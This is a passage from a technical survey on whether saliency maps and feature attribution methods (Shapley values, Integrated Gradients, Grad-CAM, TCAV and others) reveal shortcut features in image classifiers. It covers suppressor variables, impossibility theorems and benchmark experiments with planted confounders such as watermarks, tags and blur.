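$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \right]$$

When features are independent, the two agree. A confounder is by definition not independent of the feature it accompanies, and there they can differ completely. Take scenes with a single object, half of them with a large grey cube and half with an object that is neither grey nor a large cube. For a scene with the cube, the Shapley values of the two features are:

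| | Model A: large cube | Model A: grey | Model B: large cube | Model B: grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Observational | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

In the observational case, the expected output is ½ before either feature is known. Learning one feature raises it to 1, and learning the other adds nothing, because each implies the other. The two features therefore split the credit in both models. A better estimator couldn't change this, because the observational value depends only on a model's outputs on scenes in the data, and models A and B give the same output on all of them. The interventional value differs between the models because computing it involves running them on grey spheres and red cubes, which the data don't contain.

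According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland objected to the interventional value for applications in risk management, arguing that it evaluates the model at points that never occur and gives implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the observational value confuses association with causation, and recommended the interventional value for nearly every purpose.

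Chen and colleagues think the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the application, and they support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to the average one by one, in the order of their Shapley values. The predicted risk fell far more with the interventional ranking, which makes sense because it gives credit only to features the model uses. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gives credit to the dropped ones.

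Someone looking for a shortcut, like the loan applicant, needs to know what this particular model does. In a third example from Chen and colleagues, a model that predicts five-year mortality never received body mass index as an input, but the observational values still assigned it importance. That would be a false alarm in a search for shortcuts, but Chen and colleagues see a use for it, because a model can depend indirectly on a sensitive feature that its designers left out.

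### Suppressor variables

A feature can also matter to a model without carrying any information about the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work through a case with two inputs. The label $z$ is either 1 or −1, and $d$ is noise that has nothing to do with it:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $z$ and never makes a mistake. The second input is only noise, and a model given nothing else could only guess, but it lets the model subtract the noise from the first input. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark built on this idea, suggests that in a photograph the suppressor could be a part of the background that shows the general lighting.

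When $z = 1$ and $d = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 3. The gradient has size 1 for both, so a plain gradient map marks them as equally important. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 4 to the first and −3 to the second. Wilming and colleagues also let the two noise terms differ, with correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. The ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative input's weight, in absolute value, is then $|c| s_1 / s_2$. With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in the first input as in the second, the suppressor gets 2.4 times the weight of the only informative input, so keeping just the top-ranked features wouldn't help.

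They derived the same kind of result for LIME, SHAP (the common implementation of Shapley values), counterfactual explanations and deleting features to see whether performance drops. Switching SHAP to the observational value doesn't remove the problem. In the simple case above, the suppressor receives half of whatever it adds to a prediction from $x_1$ alone, which is nearly half of all the credit when there is a lot of noise.

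Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that people who use importance scores to check models, make discoveries or choose interventions all assume that an important feature has a statistical association with the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already made this definition of importance explicit. Popular methods break the assumption because they can give importance to suppressors, which lack this association. A method that can't distinguish suppressors from associated features can't identify confounders either, since a confounder has to be associated with the label.

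The other reading is that the map is right. If $x_2$ changes while $x_1$ stays fixed, the output changes by the same amount, so a faithful explanation of this model must give credit to $x_2$. The error is to infer from this credit that $x_2$ predicts the label, and so to suspect a shortcut. Removing $x_2$ in response to this false alarm would do harm, because a model without it makes more mistakes.

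Haufe and colleagues reply that even "using a feature" is ambiguous. If the lighting in the room changes, $d$ changes equally in both inputs and cancels, so the output stays the same. If someone edits only the background pixels, the same model's output changes. For finding shortcuts, I would put more weight on the edit, since it describes the network an engineer has to fix. But the engineer can't tell from the map alone whether a highlighted background is a shortcut or a lighting correction, and has to check whether the feature accompanies the label in the training data. A model that uses a lighting correction can also fail without having used a shortcut. If the background in a new setting has its own noise $d'$, the output becomes $z + d - d'$.

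Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. Pattern, for example, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output over the data. In the example, the output $z$ and the suppressor $d$ have zero covariance. But Pattern produces a false alarm with the grey cube. On the one-object scenes above, grey has a covariance of ¼ with the output of model A, even though model A ignores colour, and the same covariance with the output of model B.

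### The impossibility theorems

Suppressors are a special arrangement of the data. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a limit that holds for ordinary data too. Their theorems concern methods that meet two conditions, and both Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. The first is completeness, already familiar from Integrated Gradients:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[ f(X') \right]$$

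The baseline $X'$ can be one fixed input, such as a black image, or a random draw from a data set. The second condition is linearity, which means that the map of a sum of models is the sum of their maps, and that if a model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

The theorems also assume that the model class, the set of models that might have produced the output, includes functions that behave one way near the input and another way further off. The baseline must also not lie entirely close to the input. Neural networks easily meet the first requirement, because a network with ReLU units computes a function made of many linear pieces, and training can change its slope almost anywhere.

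One feature is enough to show how the proof works. Let the input be $x = 2$ and the baseline 0, and compare three models:

$$f_1(x) = \min(x, 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad f_3(x) = \min(2x,\, 3 - x)$$

All three functions output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness means each has a score of 1. Yet near the input, the first function is flat, the second rises and the third falls. Because of linearity, adding other features with their own functions does not change this score.

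Suppose a rule determines from the map whether a small change to the feature would change the output. The map is the same for $f_1$ and $f_2$, so the rule returns "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both. It is then correct for $f_2$ with probability $p$ and for $f_1$ with probability $1 - p$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. This is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean when they say these methods can fail to improve on random guessing.

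They apply the result to spurious features. If $x$ is the brightness of a tag in the corner, the tag can score 1 whether or not the network still reacts to changes in it. The tag can also score 0 when the network does react. For example, the function $\min(x, 2 - x)$ is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so the tag scores 0, although any small change in its brightness changes the output.

The same failure can occur with the attributes of the cube. Let model C output 1 for a large red cube or a small grey sphere, and 0 for everything else, and let absent attributes again take the values of a small red sphere. Grey raises the output by 1 when it joins first, lowers it by 1 when it joins last, and otherwise changes nothing, so its Shapley value is zero. The Shapley values of size and shape are also zero. A model that always outputs 0 gets the same scores, yet painting the cube red changes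 model C's output from 0 to 1.

Shapley values separated models A and B because those models have simple rules in which no attribute ever works in opposite directions, and the baseline already included the comparison with a red object. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but methods can still work on particular models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the methods do better on trained networks than on functions chosen to defeat them, and on image data the methods performed close to random guessing.

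### Ways around the theorems

Changing to another method of the same type is unlikely to help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods which satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar scores. Another option is to give up the axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) presents a method designed to be neither complete nor linear, and cites the theorems as a motivation. The proof of failure doesn't apply to such a method, but this doesn't prove that the method works.

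The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it either. It gives the slope at the input, so it distinguishes $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ correctly, and Bilodeau and colleagues find some tasks on which it succeeds. But the slope describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input, and turning a grey cube red is a large change.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove how little a model's gradient at one input implies about its behaviour elsewhere. They start from the set of all functions the model might be, keep those that give the observed output at the input, and then keep only those that also have the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step reduces how well functions in the set can fit random labels. Gradients are never informative in this sense when the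 set starts as all differentiable functions. One can take the function that fits the random labels best and bend it in a tiny neighbourhood of the input until its gradient there matches the observed one. Its values at the other data points stay the same, so it fits the labels as well as before.

Restricting the class of models can make explanations informative. For a linear function, the output and gradient at one point determine the whole function. If the function can also have tiny but steep wiggles, the gradient becomes uninformative again. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for functions with low slopes and low curvature, and that SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. An explanation can also become informative if its provider guarantees that it holds throughout a region around the input. Someone then has to check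 that guarantee, and *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves bounds on how many queries an outside auditor needs even to test explanations for basic consistency.

Günther and colleagues work with tabular data and leave the consequences for images to future research. Their standard is also demanding, because it counts a gradient that correctly shows a flat output at one point as uninformative, even if the engineer only wanted to know that.

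Two papers from 2026 deal with models that perform equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a proof checked in Lean, that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Models A and B illustrate the four-line core of the proof. A faithful ranking puts shape above colour for A and colour above shape for B, so it can't be the same for both, as stability requires. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds the practical counterpart on real data, where trees and linear models with equivalent predictions got quite different attributions. An engineer who wants to know about one network doesn't need stability across models, because if A is safe and B relies on a shortcut, their explanations ought to differ. But the engineer can't clear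 one network by looking at the explanation of another that scores equally well.

The remaining option is to query the model directly instead of using a saliency map. Bilodeau and colleagues show that randomly changing the features in question and running the model after each change gives a reliable answer after enough runs. For the colour of a CLEVR cube, the recolouring test needs only eight renderings per scene. This method works for any model, however complicated, but someone first has to suspect that the model relies on colour.

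## Experiments with shortcuts planted at known places

Experiments on trained networks can test what the theorems leave open. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple way to detect saliency methods that don't work. They made a map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and made the map again. Replacing the weights destroys whatever the network had learned, so a map that looks much the same afterwards cannot depend on that learning. They also retrained networks on the same pictures with shuffled labels.

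Arras and colleagues report that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed these checks, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards the negative values at each layer, which makes its maps look cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map.

Showing that a saliency map changes when the model's weights change proves little, because the map could move from one wrong place to another. Testing whether a map is right requires a picture for which the correct map is known.

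### Scoring a map against a known answer

In most later tests, researchers build pictures in which they know which pixels decide the label, train a network on the pictures, confirm that it uses those pixels, and measure how well a saliency map identifies them. The confirmation step is weak in several benchmarks.

The simplest score is the share of all importance that falls inside the correct region $R$. With $s_i$ for the map's value at pixel $i$, it is

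$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

A map of random numbers scores, on average, the fraction of the picture that the region covers. A score of 0.4 is therefore no better than random if the region covers 40% of the picture, but very good if it covers 2%.

If the region has $K$ pixels, rank accuracy is the fraction of the map's $K$ highest-valued pixels that lie inside it. Because this uses only the order of the pixels, a single pixel outside the region that holds half of all the importance would hardly change rank accuracy, but it would halve the share of importance inside the region.

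Intersection over union requires a cutoff that turns the map into a highlighted area. The score is the area shared by the highlight and the region, divided by the total area they cover together. The same error in pixels lowers the score more for small regions. A highlight that extends one pixel too far on every side of a 4 by 4 box scores 16/36, or 0.44, while the same error around a 10 by 10 box gives 100/144, or 0.69.

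### CLEVR-XAI and the objects a question is about

CLEVR-XAI, a set of CLEVR scenes and questions by Arras and colleagues, tests whether a saliency map highlights the object that a question is about. It contains no planted shortcut. The network has four convolutional layers for the picture and a separate part that processes the question. It correctly answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions, which each concern one object (for example, "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?").

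For the questions the network got right, the average scores of five of the methods were:

| Method | Share on the target object | Rank accuracy on the target | Share on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

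Layer-wise Relevance Propagation starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed it according to how much each contributed. Integrated Gradients assigned almost no importance to the empty background, but it assigned about a quarter of the total to objects that the question was not about.

These figures are best cases, because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and kept the one that scored highest on these same questions. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour of the training pictures as the baseline, but only 0.27 with the usual black baseline. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, would have lost at least 0.10 with its inventors' recommended settings. An engineer looking for an unknown shortcut should expect worse results, because she has no correct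 answers to tune the method against.

Grad-CAM's poor result has a lot to do with size. On targets of at least 1,000 pixels its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, although its share reached only 0.29. (For some pictures the Grad-CAM map was zero everywhere, and the averages leave those out.)

Arras and colleagues had assumed that the network uses the target object. To check this, they repeated the comparison with questions about colour only, because nothing else in the scene shows an object's colour. The scores hardly changed (Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, for example, got a share of 0.87), which supports their assumption. But a question about a sphere's colour and one about its material have the same correct region, so CLEVR-XAI cannot test whether a map reveals the attribute that matters.

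The ranking is nearly the reverse of the one from 2018. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation checks, did fairly well here, while Grad-CAM, which had passed them, came last. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomising a network makes it too different from the one people want explained.

The kind of picture may also matter. Randomisation checks generally use object classifiers, whose pictures tend to have one main object. A method that merely traced the outlines in such a picture would produce a sensible-looking map, and scrambling the weights would barely change it. CLEVR-XAI scenes contain three to ten objects, so a method that treated them all alike would give the target only about 18% of the importance that falls on objects. For Guided Backpropagation the figure is about 80% (0.58 out of 0.72), so its maps do depend on the question. This doesn't show that the method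 works for every network. Another group had found that methods of this kind don't depend on a network's later layers, and Arras and colleagues concede that the problem may be worse in networks deeper than their own, which has only 12 layers.

### Forcing the network to use the shortcut

A planted feature can't be used to check a saliency map if the network ignores it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that an earlier benchmark had overlooked this. Its pictures showed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and its makers assumed the background was the correct region for a saliency map to highlight. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those pictures, it also did well on the animals alone.

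To solve this, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the planted feature to every picture whose new label is positive. A network that ignores the feature can expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the original photograph gives no information about the new label, and this limit is 50%. Any network that scores well above the limit must be using the feature.

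For the experiment they collected 1,200 photographs from Flickr for each of several bird species that networks easily confuse. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a pair of similar species with one of five changes to the pictures:

- a blur everywhere outside a central circle
- a dimmed centre
- a vertical stripe with shifted hues
- a vertical stripe in which some pixels have random colours
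- a watermark that reads "IMG" and four random digits

The correct region covers every place where the change could occur. It is the same for pictures without the change, because a network can base a negative answer on the absence of a watermark from that region.

About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, the share of importance inside the region should be close to 100%, however large the region is. None of the five methods (Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the picture, so a pixel inside the region received on average only about 3.3 times as much importance as a pixel outside it.

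The results behind this average also varied with the type of change. As a network gets more accurate during training, it must rely more on the planted feature, so the share should rise. It rose steadily only for SHAP with watermarks, and the trend was slight or noisy for the other combinations of method and change. Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible each change was, for example by using watermark text from 7 to 15 pixels high. SHAP was better at finding the larger watermarks, and no other combination showed a consistent trend. This is awkward because people can spot large watermarks without help.

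Maps also tended to reveal a watermark shortcut more easily when the watermark's presence decided the label than when its absence did. Zhou and colleagues think the network detects the watermark and defaults to the negative class when there is none. A method like LIME can cover an existing watermark to test its effect, but it can hardly add a missing one. The same problem occurs in another data set, where the network mistook a sheep without a red patch for a cow.

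A last experiment with these birds dealt with partial reliance. If $r$ is above 0.5, the bird itself carries some information again, and nobody can say exactly how the importance should divide. The Shapley value does give a lower limit. Take a network with perfect accuracy. With neither the planted feature nor the rest of the picture, it would get 50% right. With the planted feature, it gets everything right, with or without the rest. With only the rest, it gets at most $r$. The planted feature therefore gains 0.5 if it joins first and at least $1 - r$ if it joins second. Averaging the two and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives

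$$\text{planted feature's share} \geq \frac{\frac{1}{2}\left[0.5 + (1 - r)\right]}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

The predicted share of importance is therefore 100% at $r = 0.5$, at least 70% at $r = 0.8$, and at least 50% when the original labels are intact. Across 120 more networks, SHAP's share fell clearly as $r$ rose only when the change was a watermark. The plain gradient stayed within the predicted range only for pictures that carried a watermark. Because SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values, its failure on the other four changes is hard to attribute to a difference in definitions.

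Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a saliency method before using it to explain the real network, by training a network that must use a known feature and checking whether the method highlights it. This is sensible and takes little extra work. But their own results varied so much with the type of change that success with a watermark is only weak evidence that the method would detect reliance on blur.

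### Rules that depend on several objects

A watermark is one feature in one place, whereas the first class in CLEVR-Hans depends on two objects.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested how well saliency maps work with such rules. Their pictures are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects at random positions, which can be a letter (A or B), a 10 by 10 box and a 4 by 4 box. There are 12 possible combinations of objects, and the researchers label each one according to the rule they want the network to learn. In one setting, the label is 1 only if both boxes are present. In another, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

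Testing a network on new pictures of every combination confirmed what it had learned. Since many pairs of combinations differ by a single object, near-perfect accuracy on all of them makes it unlikely that the network learned a different rule. This test gives stronger evidence than an accuracy gap, but it is practical only because the pictures are so simple.

Kim and colleagues compared ten methods under seven rules and counted an average intersection over union above 0.5 as correct. When the rule involved a single object, most methods did reasonably well on average, though all of them failed badly on some combinations. Scores fell as more objects were added to the picture, even though the rule stayed the same. When the rule involved several objects, no method reached 0.5 under any of the five rules. The maps gave more importance to irrelevant objects, enough that networks with different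 rules produced similar-looking maps. Worst-case results were even worse for pictures with natural backgrounds.

The 0.5 threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and intersection over union penalises a map that marks only part of an object, even if the network uses only that part. But the same score was used for the simple rules, so it doesn't explain why the results got worse. The randomisation checks also didn't predict which methods would fail, since the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed them but still failed badly here. The unclear Grad-CAM maps for CLEVR-Hans fit this pattern.

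*XAI-TRIS* makes the rule harder in another way, with one linear and three non-linear classification tasks. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which uses this benchmark along with brain scans that contain artificial lesions, describes 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image combines background noise with a tetromino, a shape made of four squares as in Tetris, and the shape depends on the class. The pixels that carry information about the class are therefore known, and the benchmark counts importance assigned to any other pixel as a false positive.

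Popular saliency methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps or edge detectors. An edge detector marks outlines in a picture without using the network. If a saliency map does no better, computing gradients through the network has added nothing to what the picture alone provides.

However, *XAI-TRIS* defines the correct pixels by how the data were made, not by what each network uses. The noise can contain suppressor variables, and a map that correctly marks one the network uses would score lower. The result therefore counts strongly against reading highlighted pixels as evidence about the class, but less against reading them as evidence of what the network uses.

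### Taking the answer from the network itself

FunnyBirds avoids this ambiguity by removing a part of a rendered bird and measuring how the network's output changes. Its training set includes birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is within the training distribution.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend this design to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. They made the silhouettes by turning the birds white on a black background, and dropped three of the 50 classes, which had differed from others only in colour. The true importance of a part is the network's output on the whole bird minus its output on the bird without that part. Because this value is calculated from the network's own outputs, it is valid even when the network is wrong or relies on something it shouldn't.

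They compared six methods on a ResNet-50. One of their scores, called similarity, measures how much the map and the true importances overlap when both are treated as distributions, where 1 is a perfect match. Another, a version of the area under the curve, measures how well a map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Similarity | Area under the curve |
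|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline picture. RISE hides random parts of the picture many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the output high. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, switches whole segments of the picture on and off, as LIME does.

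LIME ranks last on one score and first on the other. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that the segmentation separates the bird from the background, so LIME and KernelSHAP assign little importance to empty space, but the two methods fail to divide the importance correctly among the parts of the bird. Most of the similarity scores also vary widely from picture to picture. Integrated Gradients has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, which implies that many of its maps scored close to 0 and others close to 1. Someone looking at a single map cannot tell whether its score is high or low.

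Older benchmarks had shown that saliency maps often miss the pixels that should matter, but the network may have been using something else. This benchmark rules out that explanation, because the maps also miss parts that demonstrably mattered to the network.

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied how strongly a network depends on a shortcut. They put a block of solid colour at a fixed position in the training pictures, with a different colour for each class. They trained one classifier with the block in none of the pictures, one with the block in 10% of them, and so on up to 100%. As the share rose, the classifiers did increasingly worse on clean pictures than on marked ones, so they were relying more on the block.

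The explanations in this test are scores for named concepts, such as smiling or blond hair, instead of heatmaps. If a classifier relies more on the block, it should rely less on everything else, and the average concept score should fall. The paper's own method finds the place where a concept appears, covers it up and records the drop in the output. Its scores followed the change in the classifiers, with correlations of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. TCAV, an established method that looks for a concept's direction in the network's internal activity, managed 0.27 and −0.42. A third approach trains a simpler model on the concepts to imitate the classifier. None of its three versions gave a positive correlation on both data sets. (The paper is inconsistent about details: the text speaks of four shares and the table of eleven, and they differ on which measure of accuracy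 the correlation uses.)

This test is useful because a method must respond gradually and in the right direction, not just produce one correct map. But the lists of concepts did not include the block, so someone using the successful method would see the importance of smiling and blond hair shrink and would still have to work out what had replaced them.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* comes closer to identifying the shortcut. It reports a similar series of experiments with the red patch in its sheep pictures. As more of the training pictures contained the patch, accuracy on sheep without it fell, and the patch's importance in the maps rose. These maps show regions of the training pictures that influenced a decision, so they can mark the patch even when it is missing from the test picture.

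### Why the benchmarks rank methods differently

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) found in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* that Grad-CAM did fairly well on most of their measures, although it came last in CLEVR-XAI the same year. They scored maps for faithfulness, location, false positives, sensitivity and stability, and no method came first on every measure.

| Test | What counts as correct | Result |
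|---|---|---|
| Randomisation checks (2018) | The map changes when the weights do | Gradient and Grad-CAM pass, Guided Backpropagation fails |
| Arras and colleagues | Importance lies on the object in question | Layer-wise Relevance Propagation first, Grad-CAM last |
| Li and colleagues | Several measures | Grad-CAM and RISE good on most |
| Zhou and colleagues | Importance lies where the planted change can occur | SHAP first, none reliable |
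| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (silhouettes) | Importance matches the effect of removing a part | Gradient methods or LIME first, depending on the score |

Some of the disagreement comes from settings. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients would have dropped from near the top of CLEVR-XAI to well below the plain gradient. Some comes from the size of the target, which matters most for a coarse method like Grad-CAM. It will score better on a benchmark with one big object per photograph than on one with small objects scattered over a scene.

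The definition of importance matters at least as much, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' tests on tables of numbers illustrate. In these tests, the plain gradient reached a similarity of 0.98, against 0.64 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for LIME. The researchers attribute the generally higher scores to the simplicity of the task, which has only three inputs. But they also measured true importance differently, by lowering one input by a hundredth of its range and recording how much the output changed. That is almost the definition of a gradient, so this measure favored the plain gradient. On the silhouettes, where they removed an entire wing or tail, the plain gradient reached 0.38.

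A ranking of methods therefore applies to a new problem only if the benchmark measured what matters for that problem. An engineer worried that a model relies on a hospital tag needs to know what happens if the tag disappears, which is a large change to a small region. None of the benchmarks in the table tests exactly that. Zhou and colleagues' watermark comes closest, and SHAP did best on it.

### From watermarks to blur, hue and colour

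Nearly all the encouraging results in Zhou and colleagues' experiments involve the watermark. A watermark has sharp edges and stands apart from the bird, and a network can detect it without using the rest of the image. The dimmed centre, the shifted hues and the blur lack some or all of these properties.

The benchmark's scoring may explain part of the gap. A network could compare a photograph's dark centre with its rim to tell whether the researchers dimmed the centre or the whole photograph was dark to begin with. The rim is then a suppressor, and a faithful map would give it some importance, but Zhou and colleagues count all such importance as an error. The same problem arises with a stripe of shifted hues, which is easier to recognise next to the unshifted colours on either side. One could check this by replacing the rim of each test picture with the rim of another photograph. If accuracy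 drops, the network was using the rim, and the maps should have scored higher.

Higher scores would not make the maps more useful, though. In a cropped photograph of a bird, the bird is usually in the centre. A method that put all of its importance on the dimmed centre would therefore score close to 1, but its map would look exactly like the map of a network that had learned to recognise terns. An engineer who saw it would be falsely reassured. If the shortcut were a watermark in the corner, a map with the same score would reveal it.

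Colour on the object itself, as in CLEVR-Hans, is the extreme case, because a localisation score cannot measure whether a method tells colour from shape. Methods that test named concepts can in principle avoid this limit. One of the seven ways Tokas and colleagues' method hides a region is to rotate its hue to the complementary colour, which leaves edges, texture and shape unchanged. This works for a red cube, but a grey cube has no hue to rotate and would need repainting. The method also can't handle concepts without a location, such as the lighting of a scene, and it tests only the concepts that someone has listed.

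## Experiments in which the shortcut is not known in advance

In the tests with a known location, researchers scored each map against that location. An engineer who receives a finished network has no such reference and must notice from the explanations alone that something is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues studied this situation in a 2022 experiment. They trained some networks that relied on a planted confounder and others that ignored it, and asked whether the explanations differed in a way that would let someone notice the problem without knowing what to look for.

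### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Each network sorted hand X-rays into five stages of growth, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or told ten breeds of dog apart. For each task, the researchers altered the training pictures of one class, such as the hand X-rays of children before puberty. They added a tag with the letters "MGH", added vertical stripes, or blurred the background.

They sorted the networks by their spurious score, the share of predictions that switch to the confounder's class when the confounder is added. A shortcut network had to score above 0.85, and a normal network below 0.1 for every class and all three confounders. The experiment left out networks between the two thresholds, which depend only partly on a confounder.

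Adebayo and colleagues then compared saliency maps in four ways:

| Measure | What it compares | A good method scores |
|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | The shortcut network's map of a marked picture, and a map of the confounder alone | High |
| Cause for concern | The two networks' maps of an unmarked picture | Low |
| False alarm | The two networks' maps of a marked picture | Low |
| False alarm, against the correct region | The normal network's map of a marked picture, and a map of the confounder alone | Low |

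The cause-for-concern measure simulates an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary X-rays. If both networks produce the same maps for those X-rays, she can't use the maps to discover the shortcut.

All four measures use the structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical pictures. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. With the tag on the hand X-rays, they found:

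| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the correct region | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but the maps of networks that ignored the tag also resembled the tag's region, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the two cases were almost indistinguishable. The plain gradient scored 0.71 for the shortcut network and 0.76 for the normal one, so a highlighted tag in those photographs was no evidence that the network used it.

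Three of the four methods also gave more similar maps for the two networks when the tag was present (0.51 to 0.55) than when it was absent (0.35 to 0.39). Ideally, the maps would be less similar when the tag is present, since the tag is what the networks treat differently. The tag may make the maps more similar because its sharp edges produce a strong gradient in almost any network.

All four methods failed on the blur. On the hand X-rays, similarity to the correct region dropped to between 0.13 and 0.21, and on no task did it exceed 0.35. An appendix table seems to contradict these results. It gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison on the same X-rays, and the paper does not explain the difference. The low figures fit better with what Zhou and colleagues found for blur.

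### Do the similarity scores support the conclusion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag to someone who has only untagged pictures. This would follow if the two networks' maps of those pictures looked alike, but they did so only for Guided Backpropagation, where the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 across the tasks. For the other three methods, it was 0.35 to 0.39 on the hand X-rays and 0.39 to 0.42 on the dogs, which is weak or barely above weak on the paper's scale.

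A baseline is missing. Two normal networks that start from different random weights also produce somewhat different maps. If their similarity is about 0.37 too, the shortcut has no measurable effect on the maps of untagged pictures, but if it is 0.8, the effect is large. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, so they could have calculated this similarity, but they do not report it.

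Their conclusion is still plausible for a simpler reason. A saliency map of an untagged X-ray has no tag to highlight, and an engineer with only one network has no normal network to compare it with, so she couldn't see even a large difference between the two networks' maps.

### Testing for a named concept

A heatmap highlights a region of an image, but the viewer has to name what is there. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in which the user names a concept first and then measures how sensitive a prediction is to it. One of the paper's examples is how sensitive the prediction "zebra" is to stripes.

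*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes the procedure. Someone collects pictures that show the concept and others that don't, and records the network's activity at one layer for each of them. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups, and its weights form a vector $v$ that points towards the concept. For a picture $x$, the sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is

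$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the activity at layer $l$ and $h_k$ turns this activity into the score for class $k$. A positive value means that a small push towards "striped" would raise the score. One version of TCAV averages the sensitivity over all pictures that the network assigns to the class, and uses a t-test to check whether the average differs from the one for random pictures.

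Someone has to choose the concepts that TCAV tests, although they can do so after training, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* presents as a major advantage. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues chose the parts that a radiologist would inspect, namely the finger joints, the wrist and the two bones of the forearm. A radiologist labelled the example images. When the researchers added the tag or the stripe as a further concept, TCAV showed that the shortcut network depended on it. TCAV did not detect the blur, even when they tested for it. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, because normal networks showed no dependence on the tag.

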